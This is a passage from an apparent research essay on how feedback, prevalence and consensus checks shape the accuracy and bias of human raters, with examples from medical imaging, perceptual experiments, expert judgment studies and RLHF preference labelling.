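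But better sensitivity does not guarantee less bias. In *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance*, Szpiro, Burlingham and colleagues found that people could get better at telling stimuli apart while still seeing them with distortions. By analogy, a rater might learn to distinguish well-supported confident answers from poorly supported ones and still trust both more than the same content in plain wording.

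A bias tied to one feature is also hard to remove by changing a single general criterion. Suppose that confident wording makes every response seem less likely to contain an error. A rater checks 100 faulty and 100 sound responses in each style and, on hearing that most of their mistakes are misses, starts to flag everything more readily:

| | Cautious responses flagged (faulty / sound) | Confident responses flagged (faulty / sound) | Total mistakes |
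|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 77% / 23% | 48% / 6% | 104 |
| After flagging everything more readily | 87% / 36% | 64% / 13% | 98 |
| With a separate criterion for confident responses | 77% / 23% | 77% / 23% | 92 |

In the second row, the rater still catches far more errors in cautious responses than in confident ones. The gap has narrowed only from 29 to 23 percentage points, although the feedback, with 49 misses and 49 false alarms, makes the problem seem solved. To close the gap, the rater has to notice that the misses cluster in confident responses and become more suspicious of those alone. A rater who looks for this pattern can find it from feedback that says only "right" or "wrong".

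### Why people miss more of a category when it becomes rare

Levari and colleagues showed that people who receive no feedback tend to widen a category when clear examples become rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback reverses this effect. They asked 60 people online to judge whether colored dots were blue in two series of 600 dots, one with feedback and one without. In each series, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the color range, but only 10% of the remaining 400 did.

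Once blue dots became rare, participants called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave similar results. Sensitivity stayed about the same in most conditions.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, people can notice only that they now answer "blue" less often, so they may suspect they have become too strict and relax their standard. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because nine dots in ten are not blue, so they become stricter.

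Participants who received feedback also rejected some of the bluest dots, which were unambiguous. They responded faster when blue dots were rare, so haste may explain some of these misses. If raters behave the same way, feedback on a stream of mostly harmless responses could lead them to miss some of the few obviously dangerous ones.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the same division when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, 106 participants missed more Ts when only 20% of the displays contained one than when 80% did. Without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on how many Ts another 98 participants missed, but it led them to report more Ts that were not there. The shift to a stricter standard with feedback seems more dependable than the shift to a looser one without it, which was too small to be statistically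 significant in two studies of medical images.

### A standard learned on one mix persists in the next

These shifts would matter little if the criterion simply followed the current mix of items. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested whether a shift persists when the mix changes. The study ran on DiagnosUs, a commercial app where people compete for cash prizes by labeling medical images. Over six days, 803 people made 311,842 judgments about whether a picture of a skin lesion showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The images came in blocks of 80, with melanoma in either 20% or 50% of them. Participants received either accurate feedback after every image or no feedback. The app did not tell them in advance which kind of block they would get.

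Wolfe compared 2,080 pairs of successive blocks, after removing those in which someone might have been guessing. Blocks with feedback made people more conservative in the next block when 20% of cases were melanoma, and more liberal when 50% were. These effects were small to medium, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block, and no kind of block had much effect on sensitivity in the next one.

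The shift was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first. Wolfe had expected it to fade, because earlier work suggested that people base their criterion on the last two or three dozen items. It also showed no sign of weakening as the time between blocks increased, even among blocks more than two hours apart. Wolfe therefore compares the effect to education.

Whether the effect lasts for days is less certain. Only 16% of the pairs were at least a day apart, and *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently* found that changes in criterion did not carry over to the next day. That study used a different visual task, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement. How long the shift lasts matters less for a rater who receives feedback every day, because each session could renew it.

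Medical training did not visibly reduce the criterion shift. The medical students were the most sensitive group, but their criterion shifted like everyone else's. Doctors were no better at the task than people with no medical experience. Only one of the doctors was a dermatologist, though, so the study could not show how specialists behave.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, recruited more suitable experts. They analyzed data from 25 novices and 21 professionals who reviewed blood samples as part of their work, mostly medical technologists. Participants had to spot blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. Everyone judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without, in random order. In each set, blasts appeared in half of the first 120 images and in 20% of the rest.

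When blasts became rare, both groups became more conservative if they had feedback, though the experts shifted less. Neither group adjusted significantly without feedback. Feedback did not improve d′ in either group.

The researchers could also see what people took from one set into the next. The table gives the average criterion for the first 120 images without feedback, half of which showed blasts:

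| | Had not yet done the set with feedback | Had just finished the set with feedback, which ended at 20% blasts |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For novices with an average d′ of about 0.8, the change in criterion from 0.04 to 0.89 means catching roughly a third of the blasts instead of nearly two-thirds. Their criterion stayed high throughout the block, at 0.83 over the first 60 images and 0.91 over the last 60, because they had no indication that blasts had become common again.

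The experts were conservative before they received any feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that they may have brought this standard from laboratories where blasts are rare. If so, professional experience made them more stable but also biased them. More experience did not clearly help. Experts who reviewed over 1,000 blood smears a year shifted significantly with feedback, as did those who reviewed fewer than 500, but with nine people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

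The same thing could happen to a rater who checks AI responses. Suppose the rater has a d′ of about 1.5 and starts with a neutral criterion, flagging 77% of faulty responses and 23% of sound ones. In the first project, 200 of every 1,000 responses are faulty, and the rater receives accurate feedback. False alarms outnumber misses by four to one, so the rater becomes stricter until the two are equal, which happens at about 60% and 10%. The rater then moves to a project without feedback, where 500 of every 1,000 responses are faulty:

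| Faulty responses per 1,000 | Rater's criterion | Errors missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Neutral | 46 | 184 | 230 |
| 200 | Learned from feedback | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 500 | Learned in the first project | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 500 | Neutral | 115 | 115 | 230 |

Feedback removes 70 mistakes per 1,000 responses in the first project. In the second, the learned criterion makes the rater miss 85 more errors than a neutral criterion would. A rater trained on the even mix would instead raise 184 false alarms per 1,000 responses in the first project.

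Even in the first project, the feedback increases missed errors from 46 to 80. Marking each rating "right" or "wrong" treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error in medical advice does much more harm than a false alarm, the results are worse even though the rater is more accurate.

### From medical images to preference labels

Preference raters always choose one of two responses, so they have no rare category as obvious as melanoma, but any feature that differs between the responses can take its place. Suppose a company wants to stop raters from favoring longer responses, and builds a practice set in which the longer response is better in only 20% of pairs. Accurate feedback would teach raters to demand strong evidence before choosing the longer response. If the longer response is better half the time in ordinary work, they would then be biased toward shorter ones. This is a prediction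 from the image studies, and nobody appears to have tested it on preference raters.

The more basic difficulty is that accurate feedback requires a right answer. Facts or written guidelines settle some comparisons, but if two responses are equally accurate and a rater prefers the warmer one, there may be no independent standard for calling that choice wrong.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes two common ways to check labels: measuring agreement between annotators and comparing their labels with those of the system's designers. It finds that developers differ widely on such design questions and often give partial reasons for their choices or none. Neither check provides accurate feedback by itself. The designers' labels may rest on facts or may only record the designers' preferences.

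Feedback can lead raters to agree on an arbitrary standard. No fact determines where purple ends and blue begins, so for the colored dots, Lyu and colleagues drew a line in the middle of the range. Participants drew the line in different places without feedback, but came to agree on the researchers' line when they received it. Raters who are told "right" or "wrong" on matters of taste would probably converge in the same way, and their agreement wouldn't show whether the standard was a good one.

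Feedback in these experiments was also unusually fast and complete. Participants judged hundreds of images in an hour and learned the answer to each one immediately. Carefully checking a long AI response can take longer than the original judgment, so a preference rater would probably receive feedback on a small share of items, perhaps days later. Lyu and colleagues observe that anyone who had perfect feedback for every case would not need the judgments. They suggest mixing a few cases with known answers into the work, but note that the effects of such intermittent feedback are unknown.

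The perceptual studies may therefore underestimate how much feedback can improve raters' sensitivity and overestimate how much it can reduce their bias. Written responses contain clues that people can learn to use, as the Czech readers did, and a correction can come with an explanation of what was wrong. But the biases that feedback removed most easily were general leanings towards one answer or towards high numbers. The errors that worry developers, such as trusting confident prose, depend on features of the response, so a rater cannot fix them by shifting every judgment in the same direction.

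Only a long study of preference raters could settle this, and no published study seems to have followed them for weeks while giving them accurate feedback. The closest in length is *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025), in which IBM researchers observed two groups of annotators for about a year. The annotators wrote conversations with an AI system and corrected its answers against source documents. One group worked inside the researchers' organization and received feedback directly. The other worked for an outside company and received it through an intermediary. The group with direct contact produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones.

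This is weak evidence about feedback. The inside group earned an hourly wage while the outside group had a financial incentive for each task, which could also explain why one group worked more slowly and carefully. The feedback also consisted largely of other people's assessments of the work. The evidence is even weaker for preference labels, because creating a conversation takes different skills from choosing between two responses.

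Research on annotator bias also offers little help because, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, it mainly studies relatively stable characteristics of annotators, whereas the effect of feedback is a change within one person. To measure that change, a company could randomly assign raters to judge comparisons that have checkable answers, either with or without feedback. After several weeks, both groups would judge new comparisons without feedback, including some with a different mix of good and bad responses. Raters who had become more sensitive should do better on both mixes, while those who had only moved their criterion might do better on the familiar mix and worse on the new one.

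## Why years of practice improve some experts and not others

Most experiments on feedback last a few hours or days, but some professionals make the same kind of judgment for decades. Psychologists have found both remarkable skill and persistent error among them, though for a long time different groups of researchers studied each. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) combined the two bodies of research to work out when experience produces skill. Klein had spent much of his career promoting expert intuition, and Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuition fails. They expected to disagree but agreed on most of their conclusions.

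### How firefighters, nurses and chess players recognize a situation

Klein belongs to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at work. It grew out of research on chess. Grandmasters quickly spot the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider them. Chase and Simon, who studied this in the 1970s, estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Learning that many takes about a decade of serious play.

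In the 1980s, Klein and others studied commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders thought of only one plan before acting, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognized the type of fire, imagined how their plan would play out, and changed the plan if they foresaw a problem.

Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them in detail about particular cases and identified the signs they relied on. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers later used the signs the nurses had relied on to train new nurses.

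Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse who senses that a baby is ill has seen the signs before and remembers what they meant, just like anyone who notices that a friend looks tired.

Experts also know where to look. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some first read a list of every sign visible in the picture. The list made trainees more accurate but experienced doctors less accurate, presumably because it disrupted their usual way of examining a patient.

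### Errors that survive training and experience

Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, is more skeptical of experts. It goes back to a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing the forecasts of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the professionals' information. In a later review of 136 such studies, the formulas did better in 63, the professionals in eight, and there was no difference in the other 65.

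Part of the problem is that experts apply their own rules inconsistently. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from the results of a personality test. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how that person weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It had no extra information, but it applied the clinician's rule the same way every time. It therefore removed random errors but kept systematic ones, much as a reward model does when it learns from raters.

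Other studies found systematic errors even among people whose training should have prevented them. In one, statisticians and methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, relied on intuition to estimate how many participants an experiment needed and got it wrong.

Kahneman had experienced a similar failure while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure that he understood each new candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity. His experience suggests that telling raters their overall accuracy may do little to change how confident they feel about the next item.

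The two traditions also judge experts by different standards. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually compare professionals with the best people in their field, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best available formula. An experienced clinician can be better than a novice and still worse than a formula, so both groups can be right about the same person.

### Two conditions for skill

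Kahneman and Klein conclude that skill depends on two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what the person is judging. People must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

A cue can be reliable without giving certainty. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best moves still improve the odds, so players can learn them. But practice would not help someone predict the price of an individual stock from public information, because the price already reflects that information. Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, which they consider impossible, rather than to the experts.

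These conditions help explain a pattern James Shanteau described in 1992. He found evidence of real expertise in groups including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler note that a financial analyst can learn to estimate what a company is worth but not to predict how its share price will change.

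People have trouble telling where their own expertise ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 mental health clinicians. Confidence and accuracy correlated at only 0.15, so differences in confidence accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The link was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, as raters do.

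### Weather forecasters and passport officers

Weather forecasting meets both conditions. According to Larrick and Feiler, when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. People who feel 90% sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

Good calibration alone does not prove skill, but a weather forecaster who can pick out the days with a 90% chance of rain, in a place where most days are dry, must be using cues that predict rain. Air pressure, wind and conditions elsewhere are reliable cues. Forecasters use them every day and find out within 24 hours whether it rained. They are less successful at predicting hail, according to Kahneman and Klein.

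Passport officers also get plenty of practice but rarely learn whether they were right. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff in Sydney who had done the job for more than eight years on average. In one test, 30 officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on a screen. They wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of those that showed someone else. Officers who had served longer were no more accurate.

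In another test, 27 officers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They took longer than a group of 38 students but were about as accurate overall. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79.2%, which was not significantly different from the general population's 81.3%. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports a similar result for officers who use software to search for possible matches. They checked about 60 lists of candidates a day but were no more accurate than untrained students, who got more than half of the lists wrong.

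Some people in the Sydney tests scored 100%, so the photographs must have contained usable cues. The lack of feedback is therefore a likely reason why years of practice had not helped, as White and colleagues also suggest. But with about 30 officers in each test, the study could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

Preference raters who never receive corrections are in much the same position as these officers. They may also not realize that the task is hard. White and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to match strangers' faces because they recognize friends so easily. A rater who is good at spotting errors on familiar subjects may likewise expect to spot them on unfamiliar ones.

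### When practice does not match the work

Misleading feedback can be worse than no feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right. Each new case made him more confident in his method, but he was causing the cases himself by carrying the disease from patient to patient on his unwashed hands.

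Robin Hogarth calls this a wicked learning environment. In a kind one, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects each outcome to the right action. To tell kind environments from wicked ones, Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting where people learn a judgment with the setting where they use it. They illustrate the possibilities with a manager who learns from past applicants how test scores relate to job performance. The last column of the table applies the same idea to raters:

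| How the two settings compare | The manager | A possible equivalent for a rater |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | The test predicts performance perfectly | Practice on sums with known answers, then more sums of the same kind |
| They match apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Practice on typical claims, where the signs of a false one are useful but sometimes mislead |
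| Practice omits cases that matter later | The company never hires low scorers, so nobody sees how they would have done | A reviewer checks only the responses that the rater flagged |
| The work includes only some of the cases seen in practice | High scorers have stopped applying, but the manager doesn't realize | Practice on easy and hard questions, then a project with only hard ones |
| Something distorts the outcomes seen in practice | New employees get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is | An editor improves the responses that the rater approves before anyone measures their quality |
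| They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | The rater judges accuracy by formatting that has nothing to do with it |

Only the top two rows describe kind environments. A kind environment with a lot of random error can be harder to learn from than a mildly wicked one. But longer practice helps to average out random error, while it cannot supply cases that are systematically missing. A mismatch between practice and later work also caused the carry-over that Wolfe found, in which people who had practiced with few melanomas stayed too strict when melanomas became common.

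People tend to assume that the setting in which they learn matches the one in which they apply what they learned. Even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no good way to correct for them, because the correction depends on what those cases would have shown. Hogarth and colleagues therefore recommend changing the environment where possible. In their earlier experiments, participants who watched the results of a random process one after another then gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

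### How confidence grows without skill

Decades earlier, Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn had studied the problem facing the manager who never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) asked why people trust their own judgment so much when research shows that it is often poor. They argued that many decisions turn out well whether or not the judgment behind them was good.

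Suppose a judge with no skill picks 50 of 100 job applicants, and 80 of the 100 would succeed if hired. On average, 40 of the 50 hires will succeed. The judge sees this 80% success rate and takes it as evidence of skill, but never finds out that about 40 of the 50 rejected applicants would also have succeeded.

Even the worst possible choice, hiring all 20 unsuitable applicants and 30 suitable ones, would look acceptable because 60% of the hires would succeed. If good mentoring raised the success rate of new employees to 90%, the judge with no skill would see about 45 successes in 50 hires. Einhorn and Hogarth found in a formal model that people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

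The missing outcomes occasionally become known. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012) reports that in 1979 the Texas legislature forced a Houston medical school to admit 50 more students, whom the school had already rejected, largely because of impressions from interviews. By the end of their training and a year of postgraduate work, these students did not differ meaningfully from those the school had originally chosen.

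Dana and colleagues then showed that people can feel they have learned something from an interview even when the answers are random. They asked 76 students to each interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grades for a semester. In one group, the interviewee secretly switched halfway through to answering yes or no according to the first letters of words in the question. The interviewers in that group found the interview at least as informative as those who had received honest answers did.

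Interviews also made predictions worse. Across all the groups, participants' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.31 for students they had interviewed and 0.61 for students they had not. A student's earlier grades alone correlated at 0.65. In a second study, where participants only watched recordings, interviews neither worsened predictions nor significantly improved them. These participants were not experienced interviewers, so the results do not measure the effect of practice. But if even random answers feel informative, more interviews would give people more reasons to trust their impressions without making those impressions more accurate.

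Raters can fall into the same trap if a company checks only the responses they flag. If a rater flags 50 of 100 faulty responses and seven of 100 sound ones, the company would find that 50 of the 57 flags were right, an apparent accuracy of 88%. It would not find the 50 faulty responses that the rater missed. Since the only mistakes the rater would learn about are false alarms, the rater might become even more reluctant to flag responses.

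People sometimes have to act against their own judgment to learn what they are missing. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, give the example of a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives them better service and they tip more, so his belief seems correct. He could test it by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well, but he would risk losing money. The equivalent test is cheaper for a company that employs raters, because it can check a random sample of the responses its raters did not flag.

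### How much experience helps clinicians and doctors

The largest reviews of mental health clinicians find that experience makes them slightly more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians who made diagnoses, predictions and other judgments. More experienced clinicians were more accurate than less experienced ones by d = 0.12. A later update with 6,685 clinicians found d = 0.16.

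The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a group. If scores follow a normal curve, a d of 0.12 means that an experienced clinician would be more accurate than an inexperienced one in about 53% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For a d of 0.16, the figure is between 54% and 55%. Spengler and colleagues describe their result as an increase of almost 13% in accuracy, but this does not mean 13 more correct judgments in every hundred. They counted education as experience, so the effect of practice alone could be smaller or larger.

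The evidence on physicians is less encouraging. Choudhry and colleagues (2005), in *Systematic review*, collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice:

| Performance with more years in practice | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 |
| Worse on some outcomes, no difference on others | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
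| No difference | 13 |
| Better on some outcomes, no difference on others | 1 |
| Better on every outcome | 1 |

The pattern was much the same in studies with the most objective measures. The counts give only the direction of each result, so they do not show how much worse the longer-serving doctors were.

Doctors may gain most from experience early in their careers. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* used written descriptions of patients to test 263 doctors in training at Japanese hospitals. Scores rose quickly over the first 100 to 200 cases a trainee had seen, then more slowly. A review that compares doctors after 10 and 20 years of practice would miss those early gains.

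### Separating practice from age, training date and turnover

Most of these studies compare different people at one point in time. Doctors with 30 years of experience are also older, were trained under earlier guidelines, and stayed in the job when others left. Any of these differences could hide an effect of practice or be mistaken for one.

Differences in when doctors trained could by themselves produce the decline that Choudhry and colleagues found. Suppose that doctors who qualified 20 years ago scored 70 on a test of current knowledge when they started, and have since improved to 74. New doctors now start at 80 because teaching has improved. The older doctors score six points lower even though they have all improved. *Knowledge of Medical Education on Maternal and Child Primary-Care Among Physicians*, which also found higher scores among younger and less experienced doctors, suggests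 that the older doctors' knowledge may have gone out of date.

This explanation weakens the case that practice makes doctors worse. But if it is correct, decades of seeing patients did not replace what doctors had learned in medical school, so there is also a limit to how much practice can have helped.

Turnover would make the small benefits of experience found by Spengler and colleagues look too large if weaker clinicians quit, and too small if the best ones move into management. Many studies also compare groups that differ little in experience, which makes any benefit harder to detect. Age complicates the passport results because the officers in the test with pairs of photographs averaged about 45 years old and the students about 19.

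Following the same people over time avoids most of these problems. But Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) point out in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* that the many earlier studies of psychotherapists included no large one that did this. The objection matters less for raters, because they age little and their education does not become outdated during a few months on a project, and because some of the studies of crowd workers and essay markers did follow the same people and found little change in accuracy.

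### Which rating tasks allow skill to develop

Arithmetic and code come closest to weather forecasting. A fixed rule determines whether a sum is right, and a rater who runs a program can often see within seconds whether it works. Someone who checks hundreds of programs this way could learn which parts of the code tend to hide mistakes. But the feedback depends on the tests, and a program may pass every test a rater tries and still fail on an unusual input. Kahneman and Klein also note that machines outperform people at highly predictable tasks because people's attention lapses, so a company may do better to automate the simplest checks than to train people for them.

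Checking a cited source also offers reliable cues, because a rater who opens it can see whether the quotation is there and whether the figures match. A rater who judges by how plausible the citation looks gets no feedback and could go on trusting invented references for months. Expertise may also be fractionated here, because confirming that a sentence appears in a paper is easier than deciding whether the paper supports the conclusion drawn from it.

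Advice about the distant future fails both conditions. If a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, the outcome may take years and depend on luck, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. The rater will almost certainly never learn the outcome. A rater who has judged 5,000 such answers may have developed firm views about good advice without any evidence that they are correct. Learning what other raters preferred would not provide that evidence, because their preferences do not show how the advice turned out.

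Raters can also learn from other people's experience. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone. A rater could likewise study research on which treatments work or how often new businesses fail, and then practice applying that knowledge to responses with known errors. The knowledge can be wrong, as it was when doctors believed in bloodletting for centuries, but it draws on far more cases than one person could observe.

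A single preference label often covers several kinds of task. A response about retirement savings might include a compound interest calculation, a reference to a tax rule and a recommendation about how much risk to take. A rater who becomes skilled at checking the calculation and the reference may then feel equally sure about the recommendation. If the rater records only which response is better, the label does not show which judgment decided the choice. If a company asked about each part separately, it could give the rater accurate feedback on the calculation and the tax rule, and treat the rater's view of the recommendation as an opinion.

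## How feedback based on consensus can strengthen a shared error

Nobody has established the right answer to most of the comparisons that raters judge, so accurate feedback is expensive. Telling raters whether they agreed with other raters or staff is much cheaper. This consensus feedback helps people who are careless or have misread the guidelines. But when most raters make the same mistake, it rewards the mistake and penalizes anyone who avoids it.

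### What preference raters find out about their work

Developers often buy preference labels from data vendors, companies that recruit and manage raters. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes the process. The developer and the vendor agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. A contract worth about $500,000 might run for six weeks, with labels delivered weekly. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones. Vendors want to hear quickly how useful the labels are so that they can adjust the work.

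Little has been disclosed about how much of this feedback reaches individual raters. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. OpenAI did publish its instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, but instructions don't show what happens to a rater who keeps choosing differently from everyone else. Lambert's chapter does not cover agreement scores, reference items, review by senior raters or rules for removing people, so we can't tell from it how common these practices are or how strict the cut-offs might be.

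More is known about how developers handle disagreement after collecting the labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues report in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers train reward models to predict the majority label and discard items with a lot of disagreement or give them less weight. A rater who disagrees may therefore have little influence on the model even if nobody penalizes them.

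Like designers' labels, reference items written by staff give accurate feedback only if their answers are based on facts rather than preference. The same is true of review by senior raters, who may have become senior by agreeing with earlier reviewers. Guidelines don't always correct a shared error either. Lambert observes that some biases, such as a liking for flattery, often fall outside the criteria a developer would think to give raters.

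### How an agreement cut-off can remove the most accurate rater

Consensus feedback can entrench a shared error in two ways. The first is learning, in which raters adopt the answers that earn approval. The second is selection, in which raters who disagree leave or lose their jobs, so the pool's labels change even though no one has learned anything.

Suppose that raters judge 1,000 pairs of responses. In 200 of them the longer response is worse, but most raters choose it anyway. On the other 800, the majority is right. The company drops anyone who agrees with the majority on fewer than 85% of pairs. (The cut-off is only an illustration and does not come from any particular vendor.)

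| Rater | Agrees with the majority | Chooses the better response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 100% | Removed |
| Shares the error about length, otherwise right | 100% | 80% | Kept |
| Shares the error and also slips on 10% of all pairs | 90% | 74% | Kept |
| Right, except on a quarter of the 200 affected pairs | 85% | 95% | Kept |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | Removed |

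The cut-off removes the person who clicks at random, but it also removes the only rater who made no mistakes and keeps one who was wrong about a quarter of the time. In general, a perfect rater fails whenever the share of pairs the majority gets wrong exceeds the share on which the cut-off lets a rater disagree with the majority, which is 15% here.

If 70 of 100 raters share the error and 30 are always right, 86% of all labels are correct. Removing the 30 lowers this to 80% but raises the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree on a pair from about 92% to 100%, so a company that tracked only agreement would think quality had improved. It also removes the only evidence in the reward model's training data that the longer response in the affected pairs might not be better. When 70% of labels on those pairs favor the longer response, the best-fitting gap in score is about 0.85 points, but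 when all of them do, a larger gap always fits better.

Hiring new raters does not fix the pool. If 30 recruits have the same mix of abilities as the original group, nine of them will always be right, and those nine will fail the next consensus check.

Selection can also make it look as if experience caused the error. Suppose the company checks 50 random labels from each rater every week. A rater who is always right has about a 19% chance of passing one check and about a 0.1% chance of passing four in a row. A rater who shares the error and makes careless mistakes on 10% of pairs has a 59% chance of passing all four. After a month, nearly all the experienced raters would share the error.

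No published study seems to have followed this process among preference raters. But people do leave when missing a threshold puts their pay at risk, as many did in the experiment by Hata and colleagues. The correct answers in that experiment were obvious, so the departures probably improved the pool. The same pressure could remove good raters if the answers used to score them were wrong.

An accurate rater who wants to keep the job can reach 85% by choosing the longer response on only 50 of the 200 affected pairs. The rater might do this while still knowing which response is better, or might come to believe that the longer ones are better. The labels are the same in both cases, but a rater who is only complying could stop as soon as the incentive changed.

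### What false feedback teaches

Experiments on vision offer the clearest evidence that people can learn an error from feedback. *Augmented Hebbian reweighting accounts for accuracy and induced bias in perceptual learning* (Liu, Dosher and Lu, 2015) describes a 1999 study by Herzog and Fahle. Participants saw two vertical lines, one above the other, and judged whether the lower line was slightly to the left or right. Feedback was truthful for medium and large shifts, but false for small shifts to the left, which were too small to see reliably. Participants who correctly answered "left" on these trials were told they were wrong. In one typical version, a third of all trials had this false feedback.

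Participants increasingly answered "right", even for the larger left shifts, where the feedback was truthful. More frequent false feedback produced a stronger bias. When the researchers switched to truthful feedback, accuracy on the left shifts recovered quickly. Each condition had only five people.

A larger follow-up gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 48 students in four groups of 12. Half the trials showed a large, obvious shift and always had truthful feedback. The other half showed a medium or small shift to the left, and for two groups the feedback on these harder trials was false 80% of the time. After seven blocks of 20 trials, the students did five more blocks without feedback.

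| Harder trials, with mostly false feedback | Accuracy in block 1 | Accuracy in block 6 | Accuracy in block 12, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium shift | 77.5% | 48.3% | 72.5% |
| Small shift | 46.7% | 24.2% | 49.2% |

The researchers picked the sixth block because accuracy was lowest there, so the table makes the fall look somewhat larger than it was. Still, the students with small shifts had learned to give the wrong answer most of the time, since their accuracy of 24.2% was far below the 50% that guessing would give.

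Unlike the people in the 1999 study, these students remained accurate on the obvious shifts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the error spread in the earlier experiment because the shifts were hard to tell apart. Raters might similarly learn a false rule for close comparisons and still do well on easy ones, and a company whose reference items are all easy would not notice the error.

People can also learn different errors for different kinds of items. Liu and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Herzog, Fahle and others used false feedback to train opposite biases for vertical and horizontal lines. The two biases hardly affected each other. In another experiment, participants learned opposite biases for two places on the screen. A rater could presumably learn from colleagues to favor long answers about medicine and short ones about cooking. Item-by-item consensus feedback could thus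 create a bias that a general change of criterion does not remove.

Liu and colleagues reproduced the main results with a computer model. The model adds up visual evidence for "left" and "right", giving some signals more weight than others. After each answer, it adjusts those weights towards the answer marked correct in the feedback. It has no other information about which answer is correct, so wrong feedback worsens its judgment through the same rule that lets accurate feedback improve it.

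*Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently* found that feedback given once per block had little or no effect on people's criterion, even when it was false, but that false feedback after each trial shifted their answers. Raters may therefore learn little about which answers to change from a weekly agreement score, but could learn a good deal from a "mismatch" message after each comparison.

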